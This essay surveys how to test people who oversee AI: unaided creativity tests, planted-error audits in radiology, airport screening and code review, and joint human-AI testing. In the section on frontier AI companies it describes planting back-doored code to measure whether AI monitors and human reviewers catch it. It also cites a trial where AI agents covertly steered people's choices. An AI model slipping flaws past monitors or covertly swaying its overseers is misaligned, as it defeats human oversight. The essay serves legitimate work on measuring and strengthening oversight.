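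Creativity researchers mostly use a much simpler exercise, the *Alternative Uses Test*, in which people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) counted each person's ideas and used a language model trained on human judgements to rate their originality from 1 to 5. To measure how distinct the ideas were, they used software to represent each idea's meaning as a list of numbers, then took the median distance between all pairs of a person's ideas. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* lists human ratings, expert judgement and clustering among the other methods in use.

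The scores for number and distinctness apply better to clinical diagnosis than the score for originality. Kumar and colleagues told participants that their ideas could be silly or impractical, but an explanation for a fever is no better for being unusual. The distance measure can also mislead, because the software may rate a spinal infection and an infected heart valve as similar even though they require different scans.

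### Comparing answers before and after AI advice

One session can show both what doctors think of alone and what they do with the AI's advice. The doctor submits a list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms, sees the AI's list, and submits a final version. Only the first list is used for the unaided score. If the first list included spinal infection and the final version doesn't, the doctor thought of the danger alone but dropped it after seeing the AI's list.

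*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) used a comparison like this for creative ideas. It measured how far each participant's idea was from the average of the group's initial ideas, before and after the participant worked with an AI. The range of ideas narrowed when the AI made suggestions and when it led the work. The analysis was exploratory, so this result is tentative.

*Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) shows why such narrowing matters for oversight. The earlier study examined the knowledge people have that an AI lacks. With AI advice, individuals became more accurate, but their choices grew more alike and they contributed less of that knowledge. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of people with AI advice did far worse than groups without it. If three doctors review the man's case and all move towards the AI's list, the hospital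 gets little more than one opinion.

The loss appeared in choices people made with advice available, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they had forgotten anything. Fügener and colleagues found that personalising the advice reduced the loss. An examiner who compared only the final lists could not distinguish doctors who never thought of an infection from those who thought of it but deferred to the advice.

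### Ideas after the AI is gone

A few experiments have let people use AI and then tested how well they generate ideas without it. Kumar and colleagues gave 460 people two minutes each to think of uses for three objects. Some saw seven AI-written ideas per object, some saw seven AI-written strategies for finding ideas, and the rest worked alone. After a one-minute computer game, everyone thought of uses for a new object without help.

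In that final round, people who had seen strategies produced less original ideas than those who had always worked alone (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more similar to one another (p = 0.017). People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those who had worked alone on either measure. All three groups produced similar numbers of ideas. Kumar and colleagues used a rank test for originality (H = 9.14). With 460 people, this means that group differences explained about 2% of the variation in ranks, a small effect.

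It is not clear that the AI caused this. The strategies followed SCAMPER, an established brainstorming checklist, and no group in the experiment received the same checklist from a human. People who have just practised a method may keep using it regardless of who wrote it. Kumar and colleagues also mention fatigue as a possible cause, since the strategies took more effort to read.

In a parallel experiment, 640 people solved word puzzles such as finding the word that goes with *shelf*, *log* and *worm* (it is *book*). Those who had earlier received AI hints scored 10.6 percentage points lower without help than those who had received none (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because the degrees of freedom indicate that the analysis treated each person's two test puzzles as independent. Those who had received the answers instead of hints showed no significant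 loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* tested 168 people on reading questions. Those who lost AI help solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. The problems in both experiments have one right answer, so neither task requires people to produce a range of options.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students, about half of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days while the others worked alone. The ChatGPT users did much better on those days, but performed about as well as the others when everyone worked unaided on day 7 and again after a month. At the one-month test, the ChatGPT users' ideas were still more similar to one another than the other group's were, with an average similarity of 0.39 against 0.33 (p ≤ 0.001). The two groups had been almost identical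 on this measure at the start.

More recent experiments give less reason for alarm. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, had 36 people design advertisements with and without generative AI and take an Alternative Uses Test after each session. A single 25-minute session with AI had no significant effect on their scores, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Participants new to generative AI improved relative to experienced users.

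Wong and Qiu (2026), in *Think first, ChatGPT later*, had 196 students improve a product and then, without AI, invent one. Students who had used ChatGPT freely on the first task did no better on the second than those who had worked alone throughout. Students who had to produce their own ideas before improving them with ChatGPT did better on the second task than both other groups. According to BCG, Shell similarly has junior staff frame the problem and produce a first analysis before they use AI. Shell reports better questions and clearer reasoning, but BCG gives no measurements.

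These experiments show no consistent sign that people produce fewer or worse ideas once the AI is gone. The evidence that their ideas become more alike is somewhat stronger, though it comes from one small group of students and from people who had practised a checklist. None of the experiments tested diagnosis, and a student who lists fewer uses for a sponge may still think of a spinal infection when diagnosing a patient. The exposure to AI also lasted no more than a few days. Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, propose ways to measure a longer-term loss, but their paper is theoretical.

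### Scores without an answer key

Shin and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for a good problem frame. Holstein, Diener and Spitzer (2025), in *From Consumption to Collaboration*, see the same difficulty in open-ended work and suggest scoring how people use the AI instead of what they produce. In their example, an AI classifies a user's seven prompts and finds that four explore new possibilities and five show active thinking. They have not yet validated the method, and it can't measure what a person would do without the AI. For oversight, it seems better to have experts agree on the few things an answer must contain and to accept variety in the rest.

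Expert raters will still differ. One may require the words "spinal infection" while another accepts "something serious in the spine". Test designers should settle such cases in the guide and have at least two people rate each answer. Agreement can be high when the task is clear enough. Liu and colleagues had two raters score each set of answers, with a reliability of at least 0.90.

Two raters can rank the doctors identically, however, while one of them always gives lower marks. This *severity* doesn't affect comparisons between doctors if both raters mark everyone, but it can affect who passes if different raters mark different doctors. Peh and colleagues describe a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity along with each candidate's ability and each task's difficulty. They also warn that severity can drift over time. If raters become stricter between one year's exam and the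 next, a hospital might conclude that its doctors have lost skill. Mixing some of last year's answers in with this year's for marking would reveal the drift.

Adding up quality scores, as in the example of Doctor A, rewards long lists, which can change a study's result. For the unaided test after a month, Liu and colleagues report in one table that former ChatGPT users scored 3.69 points higher on novelty (p = 0.038), although they write in the text that there was no significant difference. In another table, the novelty scores are nearly equal, at 2.56 for former ChatGPT users and 2.40 for the other group, and look like averages per idea. But the former ChatGPT users covered more categories of use, 5.39 on average against 4.27. Multiplying each group's two figures gives 13.8 and 10.2, a gap close to the one reported. Most of the advantage therefore probably comes from longer lists rather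 than better ideas.

### How many patients a test needs

A doctor who is excellent with back pain may be poor with rashes, and one patient reveals only one of these. Peh and colleagues call this the person-by-task interaction and note that research on practical exams has found it to be large. Its effect on a test is easy to calculate. Write σ²ₚ for the variance between people in their average ability, σ²ₚₜ for the variance that comes from particular people suiting particular tasks, and *n* for the number of tasks. If raters make no errors,

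$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pt}^2 / n}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people, with the rest coming from which tasks they happened to get. Suppose σ²ₚₜ is four times σ²ₚ. A test with one patient then has a reliability of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. With ten patients, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.4) = 0.71, and it takes sixteen patients to reach 0.80.

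Adding raters reduces the error that comes from raters, but it can't replace adding patients, because even a hundred raters marking one patient would leave the reliability at 0.20. Adding questions about the same patient also helps little. A doctor who suspects a spinal infection will probably also write a better question, look for better evidence and give better reasons to stop. Peh and colleagues' advice to treat questions that share a case as a single unit therefore applies to all four parts of the framing statement.

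This makes testing individuals time-consuming. If each patient took 23 minutes, the average for the designers in Shin and colleagues' study, ten patients would take almost four hours and sixteen would take more than six. An employer could spread the patients over a year, but the doctor's skill might change during that time. Very short tests are weak measures of individual ability. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection tool for people who use AI, includes a 90-second Alternative Uses Test on one random object. The test may prompt users to think about their habits, but it can't reliably rank one user against another.

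## The view that overseers should be tested with planted errors

People who favour *planted errors*, also called seeded errors, want to test overseers in their normal working conditions. They slip a known fault into ordinary work while the AI runs as usual, and see whether the reviewer stops it. Testing a doctor on cases without the AI can show what the doctor can do under exam conditions, but on the ward the same doctor works with an AI that is nearly always right, has other patients waiting, and gets no warning that the next case is the dangerous one.

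Proponents of planted errors argue that overseers should be tested on what they are there to do. For example, a company has people check an AI's code to keep faulty code from reaching customers. Their ability to write the code themselves matters only as far as it helps them catch faults, so the direct test is to give them faulty code and measure how much of it they stop.

A reviewer's ordinary record doesn't show how many faults the reviewer missed, because nobody knows about those faults. A programmer who rejected 12 faulty changes last month may have seen 13 faulty changes or 60. An examiner who plants an error knows about it in advance and can therefore count its approval as a miss.

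Planted errors can also expose automation bias and complacency, which don't show up when reviewers are tested with the AI off. To catch a planted error, a reviewer has to open the file, notice the fault, and reject the change even though the checker passed it. The examiner can't tell from a miss alone which of these steps failed, and so may still need an activity log or an unaided test.

Some quality-control specialists hold a similar position. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as one more control in the workflow, whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. On this view, a company that relies on a reviewer it has never tested does not know whether the review works.

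### How to plant an error

Breast screening provides an unusually complete example. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital over nine months. Their method also applies to AI oversight, with a few changes.

The examiner first names a class of error narrow enough to plant and score, such as "changes that could charge a customer twice" rather than "bugs". Gan and Gan point out that planted cases measure only how well reviewers detect the classes planted. The examiner should therefore choose the classes that the organisation most needs its reviewers to catch.

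Next, the examiner verifies the underlying cases. Evans and colleagues used 50 mammograms from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 50 from women who showed no sign of it for at least two more years. In software, two senior engineers might review a change with no time limit before one of them adds the fault. If they skip this, a reviewer who rejects a "clean" change because of a real bug will be wrongly marked as raising a false alarm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends checking cases from an organisation's own history by having people first judge them with enough time and resources. The examiner then compares those judgements with what overseers catch under a normal workload.

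The errors then go into the queue unannounced. Evans and colleagues gave each planted mammogram a fictitious name, identity number and date of birth, keeping the true year of birth, and attached a suitable medical history. They added the cases so slowly that cancer remained rare. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case.

The examiner records false alarms as well as misses, because an overseer that rejects too much can look excellent if judged only by the errors it catches. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Together they rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations, but the strictest model also rejected between 58% and 96% of the correct ones, depending on how elaborately the recommending AI had described its checks.

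Removing planted errors safely takes more planning in software than in radiology. Evans and colleagues blocked the planted mammograms from official reports, and told radiologists that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. An approved code change, however, can be running within minutes, and other programmers may start building on it. The release system therefore needs a list of planted changes, hidden from reviewers, and must block those changes even if a reviewer approves them. The examiner should withdraw each change as soon as the reviewer has decided.

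Finally, the reviewer learns what the fault was and whether they caught it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in an agent's output. They suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a rotation to other work, or retraining, and they regard it as direct evidence of degraded judgement. That seems too strong for a single miss, since a reviewer who consistently catches 70% of planted errors will miss even two in a row 9% of the time. A break after one miss is a small disruption, but retraining should wait until there is a pattern of misses.

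### Estimating the errors that remain

Software testers have planted faults for decades. Gan and Gan cite a 1978 paper by Richard DeMillo and colleagues, from a line of work that uses planted faults mainly to check automated tests. If a program with a known bug still passes, the tests aren't good enough. The same method works for human reviewers and gives a rough estimate of how many real errors they have missed.

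Suppose an examiner plants 20 errors in a large body of AI-written code. The reviewers find 15 of them, along with 30 real errors. If real errors are exactly as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers should have found the same share of both. With *N* for the number of real errors at the start,

$$\frac{15}{20} \approx \frac{30}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx 30 \times \frac{20}{15} = 40$$

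About 40 real errors existed, and about 10 remain.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 20 planted errors. Catching 15 of them is compatible with a true detection rate of about 53% to 89% (the 95% interval). The number of real errors could therefore range from 34 to 56, and allowing for chance in which real errors the reviewers found would widen that range.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters even more. If reviewers catch 75% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, there were 60 real errors and 30 remain, three times the estimate of 10. Planted errors may well be easier to find, because the person who plants them has to think of them and tends to choose faults with a clear right answer. An organisation can check the estimate by tracking the same code for a year. If 25 more errors turn up in production, the estimate was far too low.

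### Threat images and covert tests at airports

Airport security is the largest existing use of planted errors to test people. In *threat image projection*, software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The officer at the screen, called a screener, has to decide whether the bag is safe. A screener who spots the weapon learns at once that it was a test image.

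Many countries require threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). It is used to show screeners weapons more often, give them feedback, and measure their performance. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they resume screening. The average hit rate, which does not account for false alarms, was 88% at the airport in the 2022 study and about 80% to 90% in earlier studies.

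Covert tests gave very different results. In 2015, American investigators posing as passengers tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. They got through in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials who briefed ABC News (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). After a later round, a source told ABC that the failure rate was around 80% (International Airport Review, *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*). Outsiders can't check either figure. John Roth, the inspector general responsible for the tests, told Congress that the results were classified (Roth, 2015, testimony).

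The gap between the 88% of fake threats that screeners caught and the roughly 4% of realistic ones can't be attributed to the screeners alone. The figures come from different countries, and a threat image appears on a screen that an officer is already watching, whereas an investigator with a hidden weapon can also exploit a weak scanner or a bad procedure. After tests at eight airports, investigators blamed technology, human error and the agency's own procedures, according to The Washington Times (2015). The figures still show that a good score on planted images is compatible with a checkpoint that fails badly against someone trying to get through.

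Airport screening also shows that an organisation can collect test results without using them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs American checkpoints, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits it for Congress. In 2016, GAO's *Aviation Security* documented airports that had not reported their threat image data between 2009 and 2014. GAO recommended that TSA collect complete results and analyse them nationally, and TSA agreed. GAO later noted that TSA had also found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015. TSA inspectors then formally submitted nine vulnerabilities from covert tests, but by September 2018 TSA's process for fixing them had formally resolved none, according to GAO findings quoted by Defense Daily.

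### A proposal for frontier AI companies

In November 2026, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems behave deceptively, proposed a similar test in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* for the companies that build the most capable AI. At these companies, AI agents now do much of the research and coding. Other AI systems monitor the agents, and people review a small selection of what the monitors flag.

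The proposed measure is *end-to-end detection efficacy*. An examiner plants flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all the agents' activity. The score is the share of these flaws that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report this score to the government or in their published safety reports. They cite as precedents threat image projection and a rule that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions.

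Apollo has planted failures in real agent activity to test an AI monitor at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They report that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

A single end-to-end score would reveal little about those reviewers. Suppose an examiner plants 100 flaws. The monitors flag 80, the company passes 40 of these to reviewers, and the reviewers catch 36. The miss rate is 64%, although the reviewers caught 90% of the flaws they saw. At another company, the monitors flag 72 of 100 flaws and all 72 go to reviewers, who catch only half. The miss rate is also 64%, but these reviewers are much worse. Companies should therefore publish the count at each stage.

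People review so little of the agents' activity that flaws scattered across all of it would rarely reach them, and the human part of the score would rest on a handful of cases. To measure the people well, the examiner also has to plant flaws directly in their queue.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a related test for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model. AI agents would submit some deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would report how many of them people override. In support, they cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't give the share who would have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the agents swayed people. Planted proposals would avoid this problem if everyone agreed beforehand that they were bad, but that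 agreement may be hard to get for a decision about research strategy.

### How many errors to plant

The precision of d', the measure of how well a reviewer tells faulty work from sound work, depends on how many items of each kind the reviewer sees. Write *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate, *n* for the number of faulty items, *m* for the number of sound ones, and φ for the height of the normal curve. The standard approximation, which Gan and Gan use, is

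$$SE(d')^2 \approx \frac{H(1-H)}{n\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{m\,\varphi(z(F))^2}$$

In their example, the reviewers catch 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the two terms are about 0.016 and 0.045, and the standard error is the square root of their sum, about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because a rate estimated from only five false alarms is imprecise. With 400 clean cases, the second term falls to 0.011 and the standard error to 0.16.

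This helps with testing on the job, where sound work is plentiful and planted errors have to be scarce. If a reviewer handles 50 changes a day and an examiner plants one error in every 200 changes, then after 80 working days the reviewer has seen 20 planted errors and nearly 4,000 other changes. With the same rates as in Gan and Gan's example, the standard error is about 0.28, almost as low as in an exam with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases.

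The examiner doesn't need to verify all 4,000 changes. If real faults are rare, the examiner can estimate the false-alarm rate by investigating only the changes the reviewer rejected, counting how many were sound, and dividing by the total. Treating every approved change as sound makes the denominator slightly too large, but this hardly alters the rate when about 1% of changes are faulty.

A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true hit rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Four months of planting is therefore enough to identify a reviewer who misses nearly everything, but not to detect a modest decline. Ten reviewers would face 200 planted errors between them, which is enough to judge the team as a whole.

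### Rare faults and vigilance

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Older research on vigilance had also found that people miss rare signals, but those signals vanished after a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that in screening tasks, the image stays until the viewer moves on. A code change also stays in view until the reviewer moves on.

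Evans and colleagues planted their mammograms to find out whether the effect occurs in real clinical work. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

| | Normal work | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |
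| d' | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In normal work, the radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The d' and criterion figures, which follow from the published rates, suggest that radiologists demanded more evidence before flagging a case when cancer was rare. The lower d' in normal work may be due to chance, since it is based on 50 cases of each kind.

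The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the share of cancers, so some other difference could have contributed to the higher miss rate in the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to have done so, because radiologists should try harder with patients they believe are real. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that an exam in which half the items are faulty can understate how often people miss errors at work. Such an exam would have put the radiologists' miss rate at 12%, when it was 30% in the clinic.

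Critics can use the same finding to argue against planted errors. Planting makes faults more common, which makes reviewers more alert. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1% and judged the change too small to matter. The problem is worse when the AI is very reliable. If only one change in 1,000 has a real fault and the examiner plants one in every 200, reviewers meet six times as many faults as before. Their score then reflects more alertness than they will have when the planting stops.

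The natural reply is to keep planting errors permanently, so that the test conditions are the working conditions and the extra alertness is a benefit. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for such a benefit. In that study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding extra displays that contained a T, followed by feedback, raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays without a significant rise in false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common and not from the feedback alone.

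However, Becker and colleagues used many of these displays. When they spread them through the task, they mixed 50 of them with 250 ordinary ones, which raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%. No software company would make a quarter of its code changes faulty. Earlier findings are also less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. All of these experiments involved searching images, so the size of the effect in code or contract review is unknown.

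### Faults nobody thought to plant

An examiner can plant only errors that someone has imagined. Real failures of a new AI system may look different, and a reviewer who catches every planted error might miss all of them.

In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one letter, people got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because planted targets led people to look first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, without inspecting more of the display before giving up. If code review works in a similar way, planting double-payment bugs for a year would improve reviewers' scores on double payments but leave them no better at spotting a leak of private data, so the scores would overstate how much their oversight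 had improved.

Tests of overseers should take particular care to include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. These reviewers were machines, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. But human reviewers face the same problem when an AI's list of diagnoses leaves out the dangerous one, and an examiner who plants only wrong statements won't find out whether they notice such omissions.

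Defenders of planted errors can reply that not all the faults have to be invented. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near misses from the organisation's own records. An examiner can also hold back some classes of error and use each only once, so that reviewers can't learn them. If reviewers do much worse on the new classes than on the familiar ones, their score on the familiar ones is inflated.

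*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record each defect in AI-made work, what kind of review the work had, and whether the defect was found during review, between review and release, or after release. These records can include faults that nobody would have thought to plant, and each surprising defect can be used in the next round of planting. The records can't replace planted errors, because they omit faults that nobody has found yet.

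### Fakes that look fake

Reviewers may learn to recognise the test instead of the fault. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 threat images from their airport. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Another common problem was a weapon placed where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. In all, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario.

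Of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked artificial or implausible, compared with 8% of those projected into bags. An airport could therefore avoid most of the unrealistic images by using bags more often or improving how the software handles trays. The planted mammograms had almost none of this problem because they were real images of cancers.

In AI-written code, the examiner can plant faults that the same AI once produced, in its usual style and with a normal edit history. The faults are disguised well enough if a separate group of reviewers can do no better than chance at guessing which changes are planted. Even then, scores plausibly overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues warn. This is a reason to treat a good score as an upper limit. A bad score is more informative, because a reviewer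 who misses faults while half-expecting a test will probably miss more when not expecting one.

### Damage to trust and to real work

Planted errors have drawbacks even when the safeguards work. A reviewer may spend an hour diagnosing a fault that never mattered, or may feel that the employer is setting traps. A reviewer who has seen many tests might also dismiss a real fault as another one. Threat image projection sensibly addresses this last problem by identifying its own images as soon as the screener reports them, so any threat not identified this way is real.

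Getting overseers' consent helps reduce their resentment of the tests. All 14 radiologists in the mammogram study had agreed in writing to take part, and this evidently didn't enable them to pick out the planted cases. An employer can likewise tell overseers that it plants errors without saying when. Evans and colleagues found it laborious to improvise the process, but thought a hospital could make it a fairly unobtrusive part of routine quality checks.

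How employers use the scores is harder to settle. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to game it. A reviewer whose job depends on catching planted errors can reject more work. The false-alarm rate would show this, but only after the extra rejections had caused delays.

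Individual scores are also too imprecise to justify discipline. If a department has 40 equally good reviewers who each catch 70% of errors in the long run, and each receives 20 planted errors, about two reviewers will catch ten or fewer by chance. An employer who sent the lowest scorers for retraining would have no good reason for choosing them. It would be better to publish the team's result and give each reviewer their own score in private.

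## The view that the person, the tools and the organisation should be tested together

Planted-error tests keep the AI running but score only the reviewers. Some researchers think the test should score the person, the tools and the organisation together. A programmer who reviews code works with an automated checker, a debugger, a record of past faults and a colleague who wrote half the system. Whether a double-payment bug reaches customers depends on the programmer and all of these together. Testing the programmer without them measures performance under conditions that no reviewer works in.

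The best argument for joint testing is that separate test scores for people and an AI can be a poor guide to how they perform together. Gan and Gan's formula adds the separate results, but joint performance often doesn't equal their sum.

### Good nurses with a misleading AI

An experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 shows how far off such a prediction can be. *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), from TDAI, a data institute at Ohio State University, calls it one of the largest experiments with people in this field. The researchers describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

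They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each review ten historical intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with an AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with a chart on which the AI had highlighted relevant data, or with both. A good reviewer would rate the emergencies high and the other cases low.

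When the AI's estimates were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. These percentages appear to measure how well participants separated emergencies from other patients. Suppose that without AI, their average concern was four points higher for emergencies than for other patients. A 100% fall would eliminate that gap, and a 120% fall would mean they were more concerned about the other patients. Adding highlights on the data to the estimates made no significant difference, and highlighting alone had an effect similar to that of the estimates, but weaker.

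Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have suggested that they would work well together, because the AI did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy. But nurses who saw a misleading estimate got those easy cases wrong. Follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell when the AI was right.

An average result can hide the cases where an AI makes people perform worse. Suppose an AI improves performance by 60% on nine cases in ten and reduces it by 110% on the tenth. The average gain is 43%, which would look like a great success to a hospital that never examined the tenth case separately. The researchers therefore propose *Joint Activity Testing*, in which people work with the AI on cases where it does well, badly and in between, and the examiner reports each kind of case separately. They admit that this is slower and more expensive than testing the AI alone.

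A dozen licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people. The researchers say that other studies have not found that experience reliably predicts who recovers from an AI's mistakes. The result is still a strong reason not to predict how an overseer will perform with an AI from how they perform without it.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

If working with AI takes a separate skill, a test without AI may also rank people in the wrong order. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked for such a skill in existing data from 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

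Working alone, people averaged 55.5%, GPT-4o scored 71% and Llama scored 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and that Llama raised them by 16, even though Llama alone scored lower than people did.

To separate the two abilities, they gave each person *i* one ability for working alone, θ, and another for working with AI, κ. Each question *j* has a difficulty β, which changes by γ when people have AI:

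$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} \text{logit}^{-1}(\theta_i - \beta_j) & \text{alone} \\ \text{logit}^{-1}(\kappa_i - \beta_j - \gamma_j) & \text{with AI} \end{cases}$$

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This model was better than one with a single ability per person at predicting answers left out of the fitting. The correlation between ability without AI and ability with AI was 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54), so the first accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the second.

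That probably overstates how different the two abilities are, because three questions are very few for measuring what someone can do alone. Among people who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64, which raises the shared variation to 41%. A test without AI would still miss a good deal, but it would be a useful guide to who does well with AI.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people whose prompts showed more awareness of what the AI knew and could do benefited more from using it. They found no reliable link between this awareness and scores without AI. Language models rated the awareness from the prompts, so the ratings may partly reflect skill at writing prompts. The study also can't show that the awareness caused the better results.

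Riedl and Weidmann analysed a second dataset that is closer to overseeing an AI than answering exam questions with a chatbot is. In it, 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation with an explanation but could not ask it questions. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. People with the advice also differed from one another in how readily they deferred to the AI, in some tasks nearly as much as they differed in judgement.

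A joint score partly depends on how often the AI happened to be wrong during the test, because a reviewer who defers readily will score very well with a good AI and very badly with a bad one. The examiner can account for this by reporting results for right and wrong advice separately, as the nurse study did. How people use the AI also matters. In the chatbot data, people could ask questions and challenge the answers, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. A test should therefore give overseers the same means of questioning the AI that they have at work.

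Both chatbots date from 2024 and are much weaker than the models in use in late 2026. The overlap between the two kinds of ability may be larger or smaller with a current model.

### What the AI could have scored without the person

A weakness of tests that allow AI is that the AI may pass them alone. Peh and colleagues define the *AI floor* as the success rate of the best strategy that takes hardly any effort or skill. That strategy might be to paste in the whole task and submit the AI's answer, or to paste in the task piece by piece.

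Let *F* be the chance that a person can do the human part of a task. Peh and colleagues assume that anyone who can't do it submits the AI's answer, which passes with probability *c*, the floor. The chance of passing is then

$$P = c + (1-c)F$$

An item's *information* measures how precisely the result pins down a person's ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from all items. Writing F′ and P′ for how fast the chances rise with ability, the information is F′²/[F(1−F)] without a floor and P′²/[P(1−P)] with one. Since P′ = (1−c)F′ and 1−P = (1−c)(1−F), dividing the second by the first gives the share of information that survives the floor:

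$$\frac{(1-c)F}{P} = \frac{P-c}{P} = 1 - \frac{c}{P}$$

Suppose the AI alone passes a task 60% of the time, and reviewers of a certain ability pass it 80% of the time with its help. Half of these reviewers can do the human part themselves, and another 30% pass because of the AI's answer. The task gives 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25 times as much information about the reviewers' ability as it would if the AI always failed it, so the examiner needs four such tasks to learn as much.

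The loss of information is greatest for weak reviewers, whom an employer most needs to identify. If only 10% of reviewers can do the human part, 64% still pass. About 6% of the information remains, so the examiner would need sixteen tasks to get as much information as one would otherwise provide.

Testers can estimate the floor before anyone takes the test by running the AI on the task repeatedly, which they can't do for the rate of lucky guesses in an ordinary exam. This can take many runs. If the AI fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. It takes 29 straight failures to show with 95% confidence that the floor is below 10%.

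In October 2026, Peh and colleagues made about 700 such runs with one commercial model while developing a test of how well people use AI. Many familiar ways of making a task hard did not make it hard for the model. It detected a conflict between two figures in the materials in all 10 runs. Given a draft containing errors and the source to check it against, it corrected every error in all 15 runs.

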